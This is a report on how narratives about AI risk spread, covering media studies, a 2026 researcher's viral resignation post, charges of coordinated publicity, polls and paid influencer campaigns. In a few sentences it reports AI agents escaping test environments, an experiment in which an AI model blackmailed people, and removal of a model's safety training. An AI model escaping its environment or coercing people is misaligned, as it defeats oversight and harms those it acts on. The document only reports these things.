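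Gilardi and colleagues warn that a dominant narrative can distort what governments and researchers work on. They also say that nobody yet understands the forces behind the narratives, and they called for independent research into those forces, according to the Hertie School, a Berlin university where one of them works. The four narratives are categories for that research to use, and they don't measure how many people hold each view.

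For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people each read 400 newspaper sentences containing a term related to danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. They recorded whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. The share presenting AI as the source rose from 35 to 64 per cent in one reader's judgement and from 31 to 67.5 per cent in the other's. The rise came largely from sentences about fraud and other specific abuses, and from vaguer worry about AI in general. Because the sample included only sentences that mentioned danger, these figures don't show how much of all AI news was alarming.

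Most of the Swedish articles studied in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) made no central argument about risk. Articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased the most after ChatGPT's release. Articles about long-term risks, such as one that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased less. In these articles, at least, existential risk did not crowd out present harms, as the distraction argument claims it does.

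The same shift towards nearer dangers appears on LessWrong, where many of the extinction arguments began. Researchers collected 884 posts about AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They read a small number closely and found two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts reason about future systems, such as an AI that turns all matter into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. "Tangible" posts discuss what people can already do with current models, such as removing a model's safety training for less than $200.

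To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each type. They used a language model to turn the posts and examples into vectors and measure how close they were. Each post received a score for each of the two types, with 70 per cent of the weight on the best-matching example and 30 per cent on the average of all 32. The program assigned the post to the type with the higher score. Its choices matched the researchers' joint verdict on 85 per cent of 40 test posts. Pairs of researchers, working separately, had agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

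The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but most posts were still abstract. In the researchers' more cautious analysis, which excluded unclear posts, the average score moved 0.41 standard deviations towards the tangible end. They call this a medium-to-large effect, although 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. The change after GPT-4 was smaller and disappeared when they kept only the clearest posts.

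Part of the shift may come from the method. At least one of the "tangible" examples names ChatGPT, so a 2023 post that mentioned it in passing would score as slightly more tangible, whatever kind of risk the author had in mind. Posts written before ChatGPT existed could not get this boost. The researchers also concluded that the forum had not split into two camps, since 94 per cent of authors had written posts of both types. When only the clearest posts were counted, that figure fell to 2.3 per cent. They take this to mean that few people write purely in one style, but an author with only one or two posts left in the sample has little chance of appearing in both groups.

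### Mapping the accounts around fifty names

Two people on a 2025 fellowship about using AI to improve human reasoning tried to map the accounts themselves. They started with about 50 Twitter accounts that they considered serious about AI, then looked at which accounts those followed, which accounts the new ones followed, and so on. They ranked every account they found using a method similar to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

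In PageRank, an account scores highly if high-scoring accounts follow it. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer calculates them by repetition. Every account starts with the same score and divides it equally among the accounts it follows. Each account then adds up what it has received and divides the new total in the same way, until the scores hardly change. An account with 2,000 followers can finish above one with 100,000 if its followers include high-scoring accounts.

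The fellows used an AI model to check that each account really posted about AI. They removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, because very popular accounts say little about who matters within a specialised field. For the top 740 or so accounts they collected about 400,000 tweets, had a model summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries. Five groups came out:

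- people who think institutions and engineering can make advanced AI safe
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want a moratorium
- people who want to reach AGI by building ever-larger systems
- people who want AI models to be open to all
- people who doubt that current methods lead to AGI and want attention on present harms

This map divides safety advocates into two groups with quite different demands. It has a separate group for the argument over open models, which cuts across the camps. Accelerationists have no group of their own, though many would presumably fit in the third.

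The result depends heavily on the first 50 names. A popular account in a part of Twitter that those people ignore will score low or never appear. The limit on followers also removes many of the accounts the general public is most likely to see. So the map covers specialists who pay attention to one another and does not represent public opinion. The fellows did not check the model's summaries against people's own descriptions of their views or report how many accounts were in each group.

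For views outside this circle, they compared Bluesky, which leans left, with Truth Social, which leans right. They had GPT-5 list the claims in 10,000 posts from each and judge their tone, though it sometimes took jokes or sarcasm literally. The write-up stated that 64 per cent of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15 per cent on Truth Social. A reader then noticed that in the chart beside this sentence, 64 per cent of the Bluesky claims were *somewhat* negative and 15 per cent very negative. The chart also showed a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social than on Bluesky, the reverse of what the sentence stated. A reply called the work exploratory and fairly low-effort, but defended the finding that almost nobody on Bluesky was positive about AI.

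### Earlier work on Twitter

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly studied AI ethics. For *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024), Wei, Zhang and colleagues collected 539,743 English tweets from 2015 to 2022 by searching for hashtags such as #EthicalAI. The number of tweets grew from 2017, peaked in early 2020 and then fell slightly as attention turned to the pandemic. More than 90 per cent fell under the topic "Legal & Ethical", but the choice of hashtags made a high share almost inevitable, so it isn't evidence of a consensus about what matters. The data also leave out people who complained about a biased algorithm without adding a hashtag.

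Wei and colleagues also found that the same five American states posted the largest numbers of both positive and negative tweets, with California, New York and Massachusetts at the top. They read this as a sign of strong feeling on both sides. A simpler explanation is that those three states posted the most tweets about the subject overall.

Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, counted tweets with the words "risk", "danger" or "harm" in conversations about ChatGPT and large language models during the four weeks around the pause letter of March 2023. The number jumped on 28 March, when the main news outlets reported the letter, and returned to normal the next day. Much of the jump came from retweets of a few influential accounts. The average tone hardly changed and stayed slightly positive throughout.

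The letter may have had a larger effect on people outside the sample. The researchers searched for technical terms to find knowledgeable users, so they would have missed most people who had just heard about the letter on the news. Their measure of tone was also crude. They used two standard programs that score a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and for a tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT, one gave −0.68 and the other 0.05.

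### Why some framings travel further

Sociologists say that a frame *resonates* when it fits what people have already experienced or what they want. Anthis and colleagues use this idea to explain why some phrases about AI catch on. The phrase "stochastic parrots", for language models that repeat patterns without understanding them, appealed to interviewees who were tired of hype, since everyone knows that a parrot can talk without knowing what it says. Optimists preferred "emergence", a word with the authority of physics. This explanation works best after the fact, because a phrase's resonance is hard to measure before it has spread.

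In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed old experiments from Upworthy, a news site that had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Using more than 100,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks, they found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. If 200 out of 10,000 people would have clicked on a headline, one more negative word would bring in about five more. That gain is small for one headline but adds up for a site that publishes thousands. Sad words increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them. This last result conflicts with the common assumption that fear attracts clicks, on which many complaints about AI warnings rest.

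*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), by William Brady and colleagues, examined sharing rather than clicking, using 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame", was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, mostly from people on the poster's own political side. Unlike the Upworthy data, these tweets did not come from an experiment, so angry tweets may differ from calm ones in many other ways that could affect sharing.

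Later researchers disagreed about how far to trust the result. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) tested it on several other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also tested a deliberately absurd rival theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z, and it predicted retweets about as well. Brady and Jay Van Bavel, one of his original co-authors, responded with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis of the available studies. They still found an effect, but it was smaller, at a little over 10 per cent per word. The pooled figure is the better one to use, but it is a correlation, and two of the original researchers calculated it.

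Platforms' ranking algorithms, as well as users' own choices, affect which posts people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the tweets that the ranking algorithm selected for each person with the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. X has changed its ranking since then, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

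None of these researchers tested posts about AI risk. Drew Spartz's "murder" video fits their findings, but one video can't confirm them. The findings also don't show that warnings have an advantage over reassurances. An accelerationist who blames delay for deaths also uses moral and emotional words, and an angry post about "doomers" can benefit from the same ranking system as an angry post about AI companies.

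### Access, bots and belief

This kind of research has become harder. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ended free access for academics, and Jess and Bayhan say the change limited them to a single month of data. Researchers now have to pay, scrape pages or study more accessible platforms, such as LessWrong and Bluesky. As a result, the most detailed evidence about X comes from before most of the public had an opinion on AI risk. A more recent count of 10,000 posts covers only the aftermath of a resignation in September 2026.

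Automated accounts are another problem because most collection methods treat a bot's post like a person's. Anthis and colleagues avoided many bots by using only verified accounts, which then belonged largely to public figures, journalists and organisations. This also excluded ordinary users from the main sample. The researchers built separate models from unverified accounts and found similar topics with more noise. Filtering by verification would work less well today because anyone can now buy a badge on X.

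Even a complete collection of posts by real people would leave out anyone who reads but never posts. It would show what people did with a message, but the same action can have opposite meanings. A user may repost a warning because they find it convincing or because they find it ridiculous. Jess and Bayhan left out reposts with an added comment because the comment can reverse the meaning of the original. Robertson and colleagues counted clicks on headlines, which people make before reading the story, so the clicks can't show whether the story changed anyone's mind.

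## A case study of one viral warning: the resignation post of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher whose X account had almost no history, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 170 million views. More senior people had given similar warnings but reached far fewer readers. The large studies of X end in 2023, so they don't cover the post.

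### What Coxon wrote and what he left out

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. His thread had seven posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish translation. He began by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence that improves itself. He expected systems that could soon hack anything, transform a field overnight and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it "could kill us all by the ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private.

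He thought such people carry on for different reasons. Many at OpenAI, in his view, have not taken the danger to heart, while he believed people at Anthropic understand it but want to get there first because they don't expect anyone else to act responsibly. Coxon called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, and he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He complained that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure to compete, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call the work fake.

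Coxon's best-known claim is about what AI developers believe, so it can be true even if AI never kills anyone. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He still accepts that a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories shares Coxon's view, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

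The thread contained no leaked document and described no hidden incident. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X, a newsletter by Alexander Muse, who sides with Coxon's critics. Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower". He told Mint, in *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic*, that he had only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

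He left out some facts about himself too. He wrote that he had spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", but nearly all of that time was at OpenAI. Reports of his stay at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. He had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, citing his interview with Axios, reports that he also still owned shares in OpenAI. But he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares there, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote.

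### Who endorsed it, and how politicians responded

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

The estimate changed as people passed it on. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) summarised it as over 10 per cent "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Hubinger had given no figure for Coxon's deadline.

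Two more safety researchers supported Coxon within days. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes both as Anthropic researchers. But Mint reported that Benton had left Anthropic in late August for METR, a group that tests AI models, and that he and Coxon had been on the same British mathematics team at school.

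Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he published a proposal for slowing AI development through regulation, outside evaluators and coordination between companies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Within 15 hours, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the thread in support of a bill to ban superintelligence that he and Representative Greg Casar had announced five days before the resignation. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois followed 42 minutes later. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty. President Trump answered that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed. A week later, the newsletter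 Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year.

### How far it travelled

The reported view counts differ mainly because people recorded them on different days. The last count comes from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026).

| When | Views of Coxon's post | Reported by |
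|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | over 123 million | Amuse on X |
| 10 September | over 100 million | Lichtenberg |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
| The week after the post | over 170 million | Understanding AI |
| 25 September | 173 million | Johnston |

If the first figure is right, about 70 per cent of the views came in one day, and hardly anyone found the post after the first week.

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's eventually drew about 28 times as many. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Sharma's figure allows the fairer comparison because it covers roughly the same length of time as the count for Coxon's post in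 Lichtenberg's article, which came out less than 42 hours after the post. Coxon had at least a hundred times as many views by then.

Lichtenberg also writes that "over 100 million accounts" were telling the world that politicians could now discuss extinction. This claim counts every view as a separate person who agreed.

### Why this post and not the earlier ones

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* quotes Coxon's own explanation from his WIRED interview, that it was "basically a question of timing". He pointed to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that by September, the attack on Hugging Face and a striking mathematical result from OpenAI had dried the ground out.

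Anger at data centres may have helped the post spread. Three organisations that track opinion found that most Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. People who already resent AI companies may be quicker to believe the worst of them. But someone can object to higher electricity bills without fearing extinction, and none of these polls shows a link between the two concerns.

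Support from serving staff was unusual for a resignation. But in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. The public had already turned against data centres, and two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a test environment. The letter still drew much less attention than Coxon's post, so public anger and insider support were not enough by themselves to explain the post's reach. The incidents that followed the letter may have made the difference, or the post may have drawn more attention because it was about death rather than pacing.

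Lambert's other explanation, that "fear sells", is doubtful because Sharma's warning was also frightening and, in the Upworthy experiments, words that expressed fear slightly reduced clicks. Coxon's post also accused particular companies of wrongdoing, which brings its wording closer to the moral and emotional language that Brady and colleagues linked to sharing. Leike had made an accusation too, but a milder one. The three posts differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

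### Two kinds of cascade

Lichtenberg suggests that chance may have played a large part through an *information cascade*, in which people copy the visible choices of others instead of using their own information.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to repost a warning. They can see what earlier people did but not why. At the start, the warning is as likely to be true as false. Each person has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and follows it whenever the evidence is evenly balanced.

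Ann has a hunch that the warning is true, so she reposts it. Ben has the same hunch and reposts it too. Carla has a hunch that it is false, but she can work out that Ann and Ben both had the opposite hunch. Hers cancels one of theirs, and the other leaves a 67 per cent chance that the warning is true, so she reposts it despite her own hunch.

Carla would have reposted the warning whatever her hunch was, so Dev, the next person, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position and reposts it too, as does everyone after him. A thousand reposts then provide no more evidence than Ann's and Ben's hunches. Those two hunches give odds of four to one that the warning is true, so an onlooker should put the chance at 80 per cent, however many people repost it. If a thousand people had voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

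Now suppose the warning is false. The first two people both get it wrong with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both get it right with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that everyone ends up reposting a false warning is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The same calculation gives 4/5 for a true warning. A cascade can spread a true or a false warning, and the choices of two people decide which way it goes. On X, people can also read the argument itself, and some repost a message to ridicule it. The example therefore shows how copying can work but doesn't measure how much of it took place in September.

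In an *availability cascade*, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. Nobody in this process needs to reason as Carla does, and the original claim doesn't need to be false. As Lichtenberg notes, Coxon's enormous reach is therefore no evidence that he is more credible than Sharma.

Safety advocates prefer the idea of a *preference cascade*, in which people who were already worried say so once they see others doing it. If they are right, fewer people changed their minds in September than the volume of posts on X suggests. All three accounts share a weakness in that they can explain any message's spread after the fact. To test them, researchers would need to know who reposted Coxon, in what order and why.

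### The charge of coordination

Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofit funding, called Coxon's post the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) quotes his argument at length. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so somebody had planned the timing. The account had almost no followers, yet three people who work for organisations that campaign on AI risk quoted the post within 15 minutes, before anyone else did. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to quote it, 27 minutes after it appeared, rarely posted. He worked for Coefficient Giving, which distributes the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

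Thayer then wrote that one donor, an investor in Anthropic, funds the organisations of all three early supporters. Muse names the donor as Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The third grant on Muse's list went to the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and Muse does not explain how the two organisations are connected.

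Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, looked at Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon took the work because he was already alarmed, and that the press was wrong to say the work had alarmed him. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation set up by Moskovitz and his wife. Effective altruists have long advised young people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel nevertheless thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

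David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House AI adviser, brought these points together on the All-In podcast. According to Muse, his main claim was that an existing network of advocates carried the message to the public. He did not accuse Sanders of planning anything, but suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic with this exit in mind. He also named a motive, saying that "the ultimate target is open source". Rules that require a company to monitor or withdraw its models would rule out models that anyone can download.

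The most damaging evidence appeared on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, reported that DEY., a communications firm, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. That week, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he had answered, "Not at all." Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, who considers talk of extinction a distraction.

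Coxon says in Mint that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly amplified his statements. Lambert calls the result "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. He guesses that Coxon told advocates in group chats that morning and asked them to share the post, which Lambert describes as normal practice. He thinks the strongest argument against a plot is that nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

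Mint's interviews with friends and colleagues also weaken the idea that Coxon was an activist in disguise. He had read about the dangers of superintelligence at school, as Goertzel's theory would suggest. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembered a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats most of Thayer's points but concedes that they don't necessarily disprove what Coxon wrote.

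### The backlash

Tyler Johnston made the same accusation against safety advocates' critics in the newsletter Model Republic. He belongs to the Midas Project, which the newsletter Obsolete describes as an industry watchdog, so he also has a side in the dispute. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts critical of safety advocates, then identified dozens of accounts that promoted these criticisms. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, but each became much more common after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

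Many of the most active accounts belonged to people and groups with a stake in the outcome. Johnston names the industry-backed political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and the White House. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Johnston concludes that the accusation of a concerted campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

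He also admits that some of the most frequent posters have no known ties to the industry. They include the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who see extinction warnings as industry hype.

These accounts' argument was partly about motive. The newsletter Dossier repeats the charge of regulatory capture and accuses Amodei of seeking an "AI cartel". Vice President JD Vance also wondered whether the companies' request for regulation was a "Trojan horse". The safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his newsletter, thezvi, that companies hoping to profit from such warnings would not discourage their own staff from giving them. Both arguments have some merit, because a company can dislike unplanned publicity about extinction and still welcome rules that suit it.

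### The pattern without coordination

A pattern of posts points to a hidden campaign only if it would be unlikely without one.

Coxon could have arranged the newspaper exclusive by himself with one message to a reporter. The article gave its readers 18 minutes' notice that a researcher had resigned, and people who comment on AI policy for a living would then have looked for his account. Thayer counts the early article and the fast quote-posts as separate signs of planning, but the article may explain why the quote-posts came so fast. It would be useful to check how quickly the same three people reacted to earlier resignations, because a 15-minute reaction is suspicious if they usually take hours.

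The shared donor is even weaker evidence. Goertzel himself says Moskovitz's foundation funds "nearly everything" in the effective altruist world. When a few donors support most of a field, almost any three people in it will share a donor, even if they have never spoken.

The communications firm's involvement and Coxon's request for advice don't fit the claim that nobody organised anything. Some people did coordinate the publicity, and "Not at all" was at best a misleading answer. But the email was about an interview on the day after the post, so it doesn't establish that the firm wrote or launched the thread.

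Coordination does not explain the post's reach either. The same advocates had good reason to promote Leike, Sharma and the July letter, but these drew far less attention. Many of the post's early supporters also came from outside the advocates' circle. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball, who agree on little else.

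Johnston's evidence has similar limits. People who oppose a slowdown would post more in the weeks when a famous resignation and a chief executive's essay put the idea on the agenda. They read one another, so they would pick up the same arguments without instructions. Johnston also found the accounts by searching for those arguments, so they were bound to look alike. He does show that organised interests were prominent in the backlash, but Leading the Future exists to campaign, as Encode AI does on the other side.

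A shared typing error is stronger evidence of copying than shared timing or opinions, because people who write independently often post at the same time and agree with each other but hardly ever make the same odd mistake in the same place. In January 2026, a number of right-wing influencers suddenly attacked an AI bill, and two of their posts had a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI". Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* treats this as a sign that they had copied a shared text, possibly for money.

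### What the polls recorded

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked voters about AI. David Shor, who runs the firm, reported in September that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. He also reported that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that 80 per cent expected widespread job losses within five to ten years.

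The rise in salience is the better evidence of an effect, because Shor compared it with earlier polls. But Amodei's essay, Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast and constant news coverage came in the same week, so Coxon's post can't account for all of the rise. Shor gave no earlier figure to compare with the 64 per cent, and many of those voters may have held that view for months, as the idea of a preference cascade would predict. The wording also made it easy to agree, since a person can think it somewhat likely that AI "could" pose a threat without expecting a disaster.

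Shor said AI now ranked 22nd out of 39 issues among voters' concerns, about level with crime. Mowshowitz welcomed the change but agreed that AI's salience was still low.

Politicians were still paying attention in early October. Senators had questioned Kokotajlo and the head of METR at a hearing on AI agents that escape control, and members of both parties seemed well informed. California's attorney general had demanded records from OpenAI. Both actions were mainly about the attack on Hugging Face and might have happened without Coxon. Blue Rose had polled voters when coverage was at its height, so pollsters would have to repeat its questions in November or December, after coverage had faded, to find out whether AI kept its new place among voters' concerns.

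## Who pays for messages about AI risk

People who suspected hidden sponsors behind Jacob Coxon's post had mostly circumstantial evidence. In other cases, reporters have found prices, scripts and tracking codes. Safety advocates and AI investors both pay popular creators to talk about AI, and both sides fund political advertising. The best-documented hidden payments come from the pro-industry side, but the industry's critics did much of the investigating.

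### Paying creators to warn

For a decade, wealthy technology donors who feared existential risk spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a recent turn towards the general public. (Its article carries a notice that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who already make videos. About a dozen took part in the round that the newspaper covered, including former climate campaigners and a creator who used to make videos about romance novels. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's impact on society. Videos about automation at work count towards that quota, as do videos about catastrophe, and the rule doesn't require fellows to reach a particular conclusion. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT,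 mostly covers AI through work and jobs.

But organisers can influence the fellows' conclusions without dictating them. At the closing event in Berkeley, speakers who fear rogue AI showed the fellows how to find video ideas in research papers. One speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, who left out the researchers' part in the blackmail experiment when he described it in *The AI Doc*. A fellow who learns about AI mainly from such speakers may sincerely adopt their view.

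The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, started a digital media accelerator in 2025 and has since funded 30 projects. The accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays to reach other people's audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Many SciShow viewers would have watched whatever the channel released that day, so that figure reflects the channel's popularity at least as much as interest in ControlAI's message.

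Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, whose guests included critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction by superintelligence. ControlAI's sponsorship evidently did not lead him to share its main fear, but someone who saw only the sponsored episode might not learn that he had doubts. His statement also doesn't show how much influence ControlAI had over the script.

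Some of the videos these groups support explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems doing something unexpected, without mentioning extinction. Leaving it out may be partly tactical. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

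### What a donor gets for a dollar

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate which AI safety video makers give donors the most for their money. Chen co-founded Manifund, a platform that directs donations to projects, including AI safety videos, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

Counting views would treat a 30-second clip and a two-hour interview as equal. Abramovitch and Chen therefore started with the total time people spent watching, adjusted it with three weights, and divided the result by the cost:

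value per dollar = (minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The audience weight is higher when viewers have more influence over what happens with AI. Fidelity is how well the video gets its message across. Alignment is how close that message is to what the two evaluators think people should hear about AI safety.

Suppose a video costs $10,000 and 100,000 people watch it for an average of five minutes. That makes 500,000 minutes, or 50 per dollar. If the evaluators give the audience a weight of 2, fidelity 0.5 and alignment 0.8, the weights multiply to 0.8 and the video scores 40. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

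The formula shows the evaluators' assumptions, so a donor who disagrees can use other weights. But the weights are matters of judgement, and multiplying them compounds disagreements. An evaluator who doubles all three gets a score eight times as high. Two reasonable people could easily rank the same channels differently.

Viewing time is also a poor measure of whether people's beliefs changed. Since the weights are positive, even a video that put people off the subject would count as a gain. The alignment weight is higher for videos that agree with the evaluators, so it doesn't measure whether a video leaves people better informed.

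Past averages also poorly predict what the next grant will achieve. One enormous hit, like the one Drew Spartz had after he retitled his blackmail video, can dominate a channel's score, and a donor who pays for the next video has no reason to expect another hit that large.

### Build American AI's offers

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may accept unlimited donations, and it opposes rules that it thinks would hold back AI. By the end of 2025 it had given $500,000 to its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from donors who also fund AI safety work.

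In 2026 marketing agencies offered influencers money to carry Build American AI's message. One of the people they approached was Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers and politics, and she described the campaign in WIRED that May. As Obsolete recounts, the deals on offer included $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Lorenz's sources included a staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign. (The author of Obsolete is a journalist who has written a forthcoming book with the same name and is critical of the industry.)

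The first of the campaign's two stages featured lifestyle influencers who praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, has 1.4 million Instagram followers. Her 1 April post was marked as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. The Russian-language outlet The Insider, in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, found that the post had since been edited to add a line about a proud partnership with Build American AI.

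The second stage was about China. A suggested script had the speaker say that she had just learned how hard China was trying to overtake the United States, and that her children's personal data and American jobs were at stake. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes how the agencies encouraged creators to say such things while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused, partly because they did not want to turn their daily lives into political advertising. The script gave the sponsor much more control than Frame's 60 per cent rule did, because it supplied both the conclusion and a personal reaction to it.

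The price is high compared with some music promotion. A TikTok creator with over 80,000 followers says in NPR's *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (2026) that she charges $150 to $400 a post. The comparison is rough because creators with larger audiences generally charge more.

### OpenAI's denial

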